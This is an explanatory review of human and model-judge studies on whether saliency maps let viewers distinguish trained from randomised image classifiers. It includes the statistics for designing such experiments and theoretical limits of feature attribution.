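A map can carry information about a network that a viewer does not notice. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some measures in the 2018 experiments separated maps that looked very similar. A better display can make part of the difference visible. When Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched sign as they re-initialised the network. The trained network's map appeared to highlight whole strokes, while the others looked disjointed. The sum of the scores also fell towards 0, which they printed underneath because a picture stretched to the full range of brightness cannot show it. Software could use the signs and totals from the raw scores directly, perhaps even to flag a network that relies on a spurious signal. A viewer needs a display that preserves them, and needs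 to know that a broken stroke or a total near 0 is a warning. Sundararajan and Taly did not test any of this on viewers, and wrote that how people interpret the difference still needed study.

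## Have people been asked to tell the maps apart?

No published study seems to have shown people maps from both a trained and a randomised network and asked which came from the trained one. Researchers have instead compared the maps with similarity scores or by looking at a few examples themselves. Recent work still relies on scores. In 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* compared the two kinds of map by averaging a rank correlation and a HOG correlation over 565 photographs.

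The closest experiment is the human study that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2020, alongside their randomisation test on VGG-16. It included two kinds of randomised network, but participants judged whether a network was good enough to sell and could see its predictions, which were usually enough to identify a randomised network.

### The dog-breed study

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through the mailing list of a medium-sized North American university. More than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. Participants role-played quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They were given a short guide to ten dog breeds, then judged versions of ResNet-50 that sorted dogs into those breeds.

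For each question, participants saw images of dogs of four breeds, each with the network's predicted label and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and then chose one of four prepared reasons or wrote their own. Each person answered 21 different questions and one repeated question to check their attention.

There were five conditions:

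- a normal network;
- a network with a re-initialised last layer;
- a network trained on random labels;
- a network trained on photographs with planted backgrounds, so that every beagle stood in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow;
- a normal network that had to classify breeds it had never seen.

The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, which the researchers picked from the methods that had done better in the randomisation tests. They therefore left out Guided Backpropagation, whose maps would make a randomised network hardest for a viewer to recognise.

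Participants firmly rejected the network with the re-initialised last layer, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods (p = 0.085). Most said they rejected it because its labels were wrong, and few mentioned the map. A network with a random last layer picks the right breed out of ten about one time in ten, so all four labels would be right only about once in 10,000 times. Participants who could recognise the breeds could therefore reject this network without looking at the maps.

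The network trained on random labels did no better. Its median rating was 1 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 1 with Integrated Gradients, and participants again relied overwhelmingly on the labels. The study also gives mean ratings of 1.31 for SmoothGrad and 1.94 for Integrated Gradients, but SmoothGrad's mean cannot be below 1.5 if at least half its ratings are 2 or higher. The medians or the means for these two methods were probably swapped, but the ratings are low either way.

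Every label for the unseen breeds had to be wrong, because the network's ten classes did not include them. As before, participants rejected this network because of its labels, and the choice of method made no significant difference (p = 0.109).

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, argue that re-initialising weights is a poor way to test explanations because it makes the predictions wrong, which standard performance measures would catch. They want tests with networks that predict correctly for the wrong reasons, and the planted backgrounds provide such a test.

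### Do people ignore the maps?

In the planted-background condition, the labels were very probably correct. The study gives no accuracy for the predictions that participants saw, but the test images had the same backgrounds as the training images. A network that has learned to answer "beagle" whenever it sees a canyon will be right about a beagle in a canyon. In the same study, a smaller classifier of birds and dogs, also trained with planted backgrounds, was 97 per cent accurate on images with matching backgrounds. Participants therefore had few or no wrong labels to go by, and these were their mean ratings:

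| Method | Normal network | Planted backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | −1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | −1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.805 | 3.05 | +0.245 |

Adebayo and colleagues tested for differences between the methods within each condition, but they report no test of the normal network against the one with planted backgrounds. Their F values, which compare the spread between the methods' means with the spread of individual ratings, allow a rough check. If each participant rated every combination of method and condition once, the F values imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.15, which gives each difference in the table a standard error of about 0.2. The drops for the gradient and SmoothGrad are more than seven standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise for Integrated Gradients is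 only slightly larger than one standard error and may well be noise.

The maps are the most likely cause of the drops. With each of the three methods, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They could also have rated the network lower because a dog pasted into a canyon looks odd, but then the ratings with Integrated Gradients should have dropped as well.

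Participants' ratings of the normal network are further evidence that they used the maps. The network's predictions do not depend on the attribution method, yet participants rated it about a point lower on average with Integrated Gradients than with the other two methods (p < 0.0001).

According to the study's summary, participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions" and rely primarily on predictions. The claim about predictions holds for the three conditions with wrong labels, but it doesn't show that people ignore maps. A wrong label is enough to reject a classifier, so participants who saw one didn't need the map. When the labels looked right, the maps changed the ratings a great deal.

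The maps did not always improve participants' judgments. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the defective network no lower than the normal one. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, some still recommended the network that relied on backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people may not make reliable decisions even when a method highlights a spurious signal, and the ratings support this.

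### What the study leaves open

The study doesn't show whether people can recognise a randomised network by its map, because the labels were always visible. It had no group that saw only maps and so had to rely on them, and no group that saw only images and labels, which would have shown how much the maps added. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on labels because dog breeds are familiar, and that it is unclear what people would do in a field they know nothing about. For example, someone who can't read an X-ray can't tell whether a predicted bone age is right.

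The randomisation was also limited to the last layer of ResNet-50. All the convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so the study has no data on maps from a fully untrained network.

Finally, participants didn't have to say which network a map came from. Someone could have recognised a random network's noisy map and still answered "definitely not" because of the labels, so the answer doesn't show whether they recognised it. Later experiments don't settle this. In the blinded 2022 study, participants were asked about networks with spurious signals, and studies with uninformative maps measured whether people noticed that a map was useless, or how it affected their trust and decisions.

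### Choosing between two trained networks

Several experiments asked people to compare two models through their explanations, but both models were trained. Selvaraju and colleagues had online workers compare VGG-16 with AlexNet. Both networks had labeled the images correctly, so the labels could not guide the workers, and the researchers varied which network came first. The dog-breed study lacked these controls. The workers preferred VGG-16, and their preference was stronger with Guided Grad-CAM, at 1.27 points, than with Guided Backpropagation. But the networks had different architectures, which also affects how a map looks, so the workers may not have been responding to what the networks had learned.

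The format closest to a discrimination task comes from work on text classification. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people a text that two networks had assigned to the same class, highlighting the words that most influenced each network's prediction. Participants chose the more reasonable network and said whether they were confident. The explanation method gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and 0.5 for an unconfident one, lost the same amounts for wrong answers, and got 0 for "no preference".

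For product reviews, the worse network had the same architecture as the better one but was trained for one pass through the data instead of eight. It still reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.81, against 0.90 for the better network. With an untrained network in its place, the study would have been almost exactly the missing test of whether people can tell a trained network's map from a random network's.

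People may fail to find the answer in a map even when it is there. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned the task, but the other had learned from mislabelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After studying 32 examples with both networks' predictions, participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

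Without maps, participants were right 67.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 80.0 per cent with SmoothGrad maps on the examples only, but 48.9 per cent with maps on the new images as well. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also tried artificial maps that followed simple rules and were designed to reveal the answer. Accuracy with these was 75.6 per cent, again not significantly better than without maps. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But participants interpreted the artificial maps in widely varying ways, which suggests that people need to learn what a map's patterns mean.

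Many other studies collect ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three networks without knowing which network each map came from. They judged whether each map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. All three networks were trained, though in different ways. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), an influential proposal for how to evaluate explanations, recommends a forced choice between two explanations, but people choose the one of higher quality.

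Studies with medical experts use similar questions. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three specialists in blood diseases rated 150 Grad-CAM maps on points such as clinical relevance and trust, and could see the predicted class and the network's confidence. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged whether maps from two trained networks pointed to the lesion, without knowing which network each map came from. Only 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps from one network highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. An expert can thus tell that a map highlights the wrong place, but this doesn't show whether the network was trained, because a trained network's map can miss the lesion and an untrained network's map can cover it just because the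 lesion has sharp edges.

### Vision-language models as viewers

No published study seems to have asked vision-language models to tell a trained network's map from a random network's either, though they could judge thousands of map pairs cheaply. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) has such a model score Grad-CAM maps from 0 to 5 according to whether they focus on the object and avoid the background. This measures plausibility, so an untrained network's map would get a high score if it happened to cover the object.

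These models may also be too easily convinced. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, keeping the answers fixed and varying the accompanying explanations. On average, ordinary, plausible-sounding explanations misled the models about as much as deliberately persuasive arguments. The explanations were not saliency maps, but a model with this weakness might also accept a map that merely looks sensible.

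The nearest result with an AI model as the judge concerns language models. Researchers often break a network's internal activity down into features, have a language model describe each feature in words, and score how well the description predicts which text activates it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared these scores for trained and randomised transformers, using 100 features per layer examined. The randomised networks' scores were much closer to the trained network's than to those of a control designed to perform at chance level. This shows that a high score from an AI judge is not evidence of training, but it leaves open whether the judge could have identified the trained network, because it was never asked to.

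### The missing experiment

In a direct test, the viewer would see a photograph and two maps of it side by side, one from a trained network and one from a randomised network, and choose the trained network's map. Both maps would use the same attribution method, colours and normalisation. They would also explain the same class, because otherwise the viewer would be comparing a map for "junco" with a map for whichever class the random network scored highest. The viewer would not see the predicted labels or the original size of the scores, since either could reveal which map came from the trained network.

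The experiment should include methods that behave differently under randomisation, such as the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. It should also randomise different amounts of the network: the last layer, the upper half and every layer. Each pair needs fresh random weights, or viewers might learn the quirks of one random network. For Integrated Gradients, the researchers should test a one-colour and a two-colour display, because much of the difference between the maps is in the signs. Some viewers should also see one map at a time, as a doctor would, and say whether the network was trained.

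Feedback also changes what the experiment measures, from what people recognise unprompted to whether they can learn to use a visible difference. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) had online workers predict the answers of a text model that always picked the first occurrence of the question's last word. The workers saw the model's real answer after each attempt. Those who saw no highlighted words predicted its answer 16 per cent of the time, while those who saw words highlighted by the gradient reached 69 per cent. Accuracy rose after about 15 examples for workers with highlights, but didn't improve for those without.

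A final round with new photographs and a new trained network would show whether viewers had learned something general about saliency maps or only what one network's maps look like.

Viewers without feedback could do worse than chance. With Guided Backpropagation, the untrained VGG-16 reproduces the photograph more completely than the trained one, so a viewer who assumes that the clearer picture comes from the better network would choose the untrained one. If this happened consistently, it would show that the maps look different and that people misinterpret the difference. The statistical test should therefore check for scores both above and below 50 per cent.

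#### Measuring sensitivity

The percentage of correct answers depends on the format of the task, so psychologists convert it into a measure of sensitivity called $d'$ ("d-prime"). They assume that each map gives the viewer an impression of how "trained" it looks, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of map. Then $d'$ is the average impression for maps from trained networks minus the average for maps from random networks. If $d'$ is 0, the viewer can't tell the two kinds apart.

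A viewer who sees a pair picks the map with the stronger impression. The difference between two independent impressions has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the probability $p$ of a correct choice is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 60 per cent correct, $\Phi^{-1}(0.6)$ is 0.253, so $d'$ is about 0.36. That is a weak sensitivity, with the two distributions overlapping almost completely.

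If viewers see one map at a time, $d'$ comes from two rates: the share $H$ of trained networks' maps that they call trained, and the share $F$ of randomised networks' maps that they wrongly call trained:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

A trusting viewer might say "trained" for 95 per cent of the trained networks' maps and 90 per cent of the random networks' maps. With equal numbers of both, only 52.5 per cent of the answers are correct, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But $d'$ is 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, the same as for the viewer who gets 60 per cent of the pairs right. The trusting viewer can tell the maps apart equally well but is too willing to say "trained". This distinction is important for saliency maps because people are inclined to accept a map that shows the object they expect.

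#### How many trials?

The number of trials depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size), the usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 .$$

For $p = 0.6$, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 trials. Smaller effects need far more:

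| Correct choices | $d'$ | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 783 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 194 |
| 65% | 0.54 | 85 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 29 |

People might be able to tell the maps apart even if a result were not significant. If viewers got exactly half of 194 pairs right, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 43 to 57 per cent. That would rule out a true rate of 60 per cent but not one of 55 per cent.

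The trials must also be independent, and answers from the same person usually aren't, because some people are better at the task than others. If each viewer judges $m$ pairs and the correlation between answers from the same viewer is $\rho$, the required number of trials grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 380 trials from 19 viewers instead of 194. Reusing photographs creates a similar problem.

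Testing four methods at three depths of randomisation would take 12 times as many trials, or about 4,500. An ordinary online study could collect that many. González and colleagues collected 4,300 answers from 123 workers and paid each $5.25 for about 20 minutes of work.

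## Do people notice when a map says nothing about the model?

Researchers can test whether people respond to the content of a saliency map, without asking them where it came from, by randomly assigning them to groups that see the same images and predictions but different maps. One group gets real maps and another gets uninformative ones, such as random blobs. If the groups differ in accuracy, trust or how well they can predict the model's behaviour, the maps must have caused the difference. Holding the predictions fixed also avoids the problem in the dog-breed study, where wrong labels revealed which network had the re-initialised layer.

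Adding a group that sees no maps lets a study measure the effect of simply having a map. Suppose people are right 60 per cent of the time without maps, 66 per cent with uninformative maps and 68 per cent with real ones. Of the 8 points that real maps add, 6 come from having any map at all, perhaps because it makes people look at the image for longer, and only 2 come from the map's content.

If people behave the same with real and uninformative maps, they may have missed the difference, or they may have noticed it and decided that the prediction was good enough. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so it helps to ask participants afterwards what they thought of the maps.

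### Guessing ages with good, faulty and random maps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Depending on their group, participants guessed alone, with a neural network's estimate, or with both the estimate and a saliency map. People and the network are both moderately good at this task and often disagree, so a map could influence participants' guesses. The network had beaten earlier human guesses on half of the photographs and done worse on the other half.

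Participants got estimates from the same network whichever map they saw. The good maps were Integrated Gradients maps of that network and mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose. The faulty maps came from a second network, whose training photographs contained a spurious signal in that the background's brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. For the random maps, the researchers scattered blobs around a point near the edge of the picture, without using the photograph or any network.

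| Group | Mean error in years (95% interval) | Distance from the estimate, compared with "estimate only" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – |
| Estimate only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | 0 |
| Estimate and good map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Estimate and faulty map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

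Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the network's estimate, so a negative number in the last column means more trust. This measures agreement rather than trust, because someone who would have guessed the same age anyway also counts as trusting.

After adjustment for differences between photographs and between participants, seeing the network's estimate reduced the error by 1.8 years compared with guessing alone (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 2.6). Adding a map made no significant difference to accuracy or trust, and neither did the quality of the map. Another group saw no maps, but its instructions introduced the network as "Pat", a fallible teammate pictured as a robot. That group's mean error was 8.0 years, the same as with the good maps.

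Some participants noticed that the random maps were wrong. One reported giving the estimate little weight because the network seemed to pick inaccurate locations. Another wrote that it "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted its age estimates because they sounded mostly right. On average, however, participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.05 for the faulty maps and 5.37 for the good ones. A single survey item covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so a high rating could simply mean that a participant understood the colours.

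It was sensible for participants to follow the estimates, because the estimates came from a good network whatever the map showed, and the instructions stated that network's accuracy. Chu and colleagues also showed the faulty or the random maps to two further groups without stating the accuracy, but trust did not fall significantly in these groups either. No group saw the second network's own estimates, so the trial did not test whether a map that highlights the wall would keep people from relying on a network that really does use the wall.

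### Checking a classifier's labels

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) gave people a task that depends more directly on the network. Participants saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. After five practice questions with feedback, they answered 40 questions, including 10 attention checks. The study had 161 participants for general ImageNet photographs and 159 for photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

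Each participant received only one kind of help. Some saw only the label and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence. The uninformative control was a salient-object map, made without reference to the ResNet-34 by a separate network trained to mark the most prominent object in a picture. The last group saw three "nearest neighbours" instead of a map. These were the training photographs of the predicted class that the ResNet-34 represented most similarly to the image.

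| Help in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, participants did about as well with Grad-CAM as with no map or with a salient-object map, which doesn't use the classifier. They did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with either map. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the network had labelled it correctly. A bird with a bright patch on it looks much the same under the right and the wrong species name, but photographs of the wrong species let the viewer see that the plumage doesn't match.

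If Grad-CAM and the control, a salient-object map, both mark the bird, viewers have little difference to notice, so similar scores don't prove that people would overlook an obviously wrong map. The random blobs in the age experiment were a stronger test of that.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. The network was wrong on two thirds of the images, half of which were adversarial (altered slightly to cause a mistake). The researchers estimated that, on the natural mix of ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence would be right 80.8 per cent of the time, participants with only the label and confidence 84.8 per cent, and participants with maps up to 88.8 per cent. They credit about half of the improvement over the program to the maps. But the salient-object group also shared in this benefit, so the benefit, if it is real, does not require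 information about the classifier, and drawing attention to the main object may be enough to produce it.

#### Did the maps make people better judges, or more willing to agree?

On the dog photographs, participants with Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than those with salient-object maps or no map. The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues gives accuracy separately for correct and wrong labels, excluding the adversarial images. From this we can calculate how often each group accepted correct labels and how often it accepted wrong ones, and convert the two rates into the sensitivity measure $d'$.

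| Help | Accepted correct labels | Accepted wrong labels | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM map | 78% | 61% | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 79% | 68% | 0.35 |
| Salient-object map | 71% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 80% | 67% | 0.39 |

Every group was poor at telling correct labels from wrong ones, and neither Grad-CAM nor the salient-object map made much difference. The groups differed more in how readily they accepted labels. People shown Extremal Perturbation maps accepted more labels, both correct and wrong, which leads to many mistakes when most labels are wrong.

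It does less harm in ordinary use, where the network labels about 77 per cent of dogs correctly. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that on the natural mix of dog photographs, the nearest-neighbour group would have been right 82.9 per cent of the time, more than any other group, although it scored second worst on the test images. So a ranking of explanations can reverse when the share of wrong labels changes, even if each person's judgement stays the same.

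The salient-object group accepted the fewest labels. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of its maps, which would mean that people responded to the maps' content and became more suspicious when a map didn't fit the label. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the result, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 30 people and the difference from Grad-CAM was about 6 points.

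### Explanations written for a different case

A mismatched explanation is another kind of uninformative control. It is a real explanation of a different input, so it has the usual style and level of detail. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this control with written explanations, and with language models in place of human participants.

The forecasting model predicted a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the attribution scores for each forecast into a short text. The same two models then acted as judges, estimating which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. The judges always saw the data, the attribution scores and the forecasting model's general accuracy. They also saw the text for that week, the text for another week or no text.

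The judges were right in 45.0 per cent of cases without a text, 47.9 per cent with the real text and 45.8 per cent with the mismatched one. None of these differences was significant. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real one (p = 0.002) and 3.90 with the mismatched one (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence, whatever it contains. The averages are consistent with this, but the effect of the mismatched text fell just short of significance.

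Explanations did affect the judges in another experiment, where they had to spot unreliable forecasts made from input data the researchers had corrupted. They caught 30 per cent of these forecasts without a text explanation and only 15 per cent with one, a significant drop. The texts described the corrupted forecasts faithfully, which made the forecasts sound reasonable.

Language models may respond to a text differently from people, and text differs from a heatmap. Readers would often spot a pixel-level map made for another photograph, because its outlines wouldn't match the picture underneath. They might not notice a coarse Grad-CAM map of another centred object. Lukassen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shymanski, Brue and Sen in which human users found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

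### No difference detected, or shown to be equal?

Three of these comparisons found no significant difference in accuracy: good versus random maps in the age experiment, Grad-CAM versus the salient-object map, and real versus mismatched texts. These results do not show that the explanations compared were equally good. To show that two explanations are equal for practical purposes, researchers must choose the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

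Lukassen and colleagues did set a margin, of about 5 percentage points either way, but their results were too uncertain to meet it. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.06 for the mismatched text compared with no text, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.58 to 1.89. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. From a starting accuracy of 45 per cent with no text, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 32 to 61 per cent with the mismatched text.

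Chu and colleagues calculated that their age experiment had enough guesses for a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference. The mean errors with good and random maps differed by 0.7 years. If we treat the groups as independent, the intervals in the table imply a 95 per cent interval for this difference of about 0 to 1.4 years. The good maps may therefore have helped by more than a year compared with random ones, or not at all. The effect on trust is just as uncertain. Random maps may have moved guesses anywhere from 0.3 years closer to the model's estimate to 1.5 years further from it. A 1.5-year shift would be large compared with the regression's baseline distance of 3.7 years.

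On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had an advantage of 0.5 points over the control, the salient-object map. The reported standard deviations (8.11 and 7.63 points) and group sizes (31 and 34) give a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 points in favour of the salient-object map to 4.4 points in favour of Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues count the 3.5-point advantage of nearest neighbours over Grad-CAM as a real improvement, and an equally large advantage of Grad-CAM over the control would fit the data.

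A study that aimed to show equality would need many more people. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a margin $\Delta$, the number per group for an 80 per cent chance of success, if there is truly no difference, is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 7.9$ and a margin of 3 points, this gives about 119 people per group, nearly four times as many as in the experiment.

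### When the content of a map matters

The results look different when people have to predict the classifier's decisions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants first studied images together with the classifier's decisions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its decisions on new images, so a map could help only if it had taught them something that applied beyond the images they had studied.

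The control group studied bottom-up saliency maps, which mark the places in an image that tend to attract the eye. An algorithm calculates them from the image alone, so they are the same for every classifier. This control also accounts for the possibility that any map makes people engage more with the images.

The experiment covered three situations. In the first, a classifier for huskies and wolves had a bias for participants to discover. In the second, a classifier identified leaves, a task too difficult for an untrained person, so participants had to work out an unfamiliar visual strategy. The third used ImageNet photographs and concerned the classifier's mistakes. Colin and colleagues report a "Utility" score, which is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so a score of 1 means the two were equally accurate. If people without maps were right 60 per cent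 of the time, a score of 0.95 would mean the group was right 57 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | Utility of the control map | Did any real map help significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | Yes |
| Leaves | 1.02 | Yes |
| ImageNet | 0.94 | No |

Colin and colleagues describe the control map as lowering accuracy. If it did, that would be more interesting than no effect, because people who ignore a map should do as well as people who never see one. People who did worse must have used the map and drawn false conclusions about the classifier from it, without noticing that it had nothing to do with the model.

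However, the figures do not establish such a drop. The control group did slightly worse than the group without maps on two datasets and slightly better on the third, and the researchers report no significance test for this comparison. Differences this small, in both directions, could easily be due to chance.

For the husky and leaf images, some real maps made participants significantly better at predicting the classifier's output, while participants given control maps were about as accurate as those given no map. The improvement probably came from what the real maps showed, because the control group also had a map to look at. On ImageNet, no real map helped significantly, so comparing real maps with the control can reveal little there.

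The same is true of the age experiment. A map can show that the network used the skin around the eyes, but not how many years a wrinkle adds, and the participant can already see the wrinkle. Replacing a good map with random blobs therefore removes little that the participant could have used. In the label-checking task, highlighting the main object doesn't show whether its label is right. In the electricity experiment, the texts mostly restated scores that the judges already had.

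Predicting a biased classifier is different because the participant needs to know which part of the image drives its decisions, and a map can show that. But the type of task doesn't explain everything, since participants in the ImageNet experiment also had to predict the classifier. The maps there may have contained too little information about its mistakes, or participants may have missed the pattern.

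An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing participants the husky and wolf classifier's decisions alongside convincing but false maps, for example from a second network with a different bias. Researchers could count how often participants predicted the second network's decisions instead of the first's, as they would if they relied on the maps. Researchers could also ask participants whether the maps matched the decisions they had seen. Participants who noticed the mismatch and those who never looked at the maps might predict equally well, but they should answer this question differently.

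## Can people read from a map what the model relies on?

Viewers tend to take a bright region as a sign that the model's output depends on it, but brightness and reliance can come apart even in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model scores hand X-rays for the class "pre-puberty" from two inputs. The first, $b$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the bones look like a young child's. The second, $t$, is 1 if the film carries a hospital tag and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

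$$f(b, t) = \min(1,\; b + t).$$

A young child's X-ray with a tag has $b = 1$ and $t = 1$, so the score is 1. Along the straight line from a baseline of zeros, the score reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat, so Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5. The map shows the tag as bright as the bones, but erasing the tag leaves the score at 1. An older child's X-ray without a tag might have $b = 0.2$ and $t = 0$. Integrated Gradients then gives $(0.2, 0)$, so the corner where a tag would go is dark, but adding a tag raises the score from 0.2 to 1. A viewer who equates brightness with reliance would misjudge how the tag affects the score in both X-rays.

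The plain gradient is a better guide to the tag here. It is $(0, 0)$ for the first X-ray and $(1, 1)$ for the second. But the gradient is zero where the score has levelled off, so the first map is completely black.

### Why the scores may not settle the question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods has this kind of problem. These methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning roughly that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which credits each feature with its average effect as features are added to the input in different orders.

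Suppose a model has one input $x$, and its output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 1$. Completeness then forces the score of $x$ to be 1, whatever the output is at other values of $x$. The output could rise steadily, so a slightly larger $x$ would raise it further. It could reach 1 early and stay flat, so a slightly larger $x$ would change nothing. Or it could overshoot to 2 and be falling at $x = 1$, so a slightly larger $x$ would lower it. All three models produce the same map. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

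A person or program that judges by the scores alone must give the same answer for all three models. So in the worst case, no rule based on the scores predicts how the output responds to changes near the input better than guessing does. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to contain such bends, and neural networks easily meet that requirement. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several practical tasks, including detecting spurious features.

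The theorems show that these methods can fail, but don't show that they fail on most trained networks, whose outputs may change less erratically as the input changes. They also don't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, whose scores are not complete. The researchers recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For the hospital tag, this means erasing it and checking whether the model's answer changes.

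### Captions or pictures?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built real networks for which they could determine, at least approximately, what each one relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. In one training set the word always named the object. In others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words, so a photograph of a cab might have the caption "rabbit". They trained one network on each of four such sets.

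They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network should do well on these only if it had learned to recognise the objects rather than read the captions. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the number of random captions in the training set, so reliable captions had evidently led the network to use them.

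The test gives only an approximate answer, because a network trained on reliable captions might, like the model $\min(1, b + t)$, recognise a cab from the picture alone and also from the word alone. This doubt doesn't apply to the network trained entirely on random captions, because those words carried no information about the class.

In the human experiment, 50 online workers saw maps from one of two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture was to the model and how important the caption was, each on a ten-point scale. The worker then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

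Workers correctly identified the more important of the two from the maps only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Fifty workers did six tasks each, giving 300 judgements, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points if we treat the judgements as independent. The result rules out a strong ability to read these maps but not a slight one. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

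However, the workers weren't simply guessing. When they saw cab maps from the network trained on reliable captions, they wrongly rated the caption as more important than the picture. When the maps came from the network trained on random captions, they saw no difference in importance between the two, even though the picture was the only useful thing that network could have learned from. Whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not. Much of the failure may lie in the maps, since even workers who read both carefully would have reached conflicting answers about the same network.

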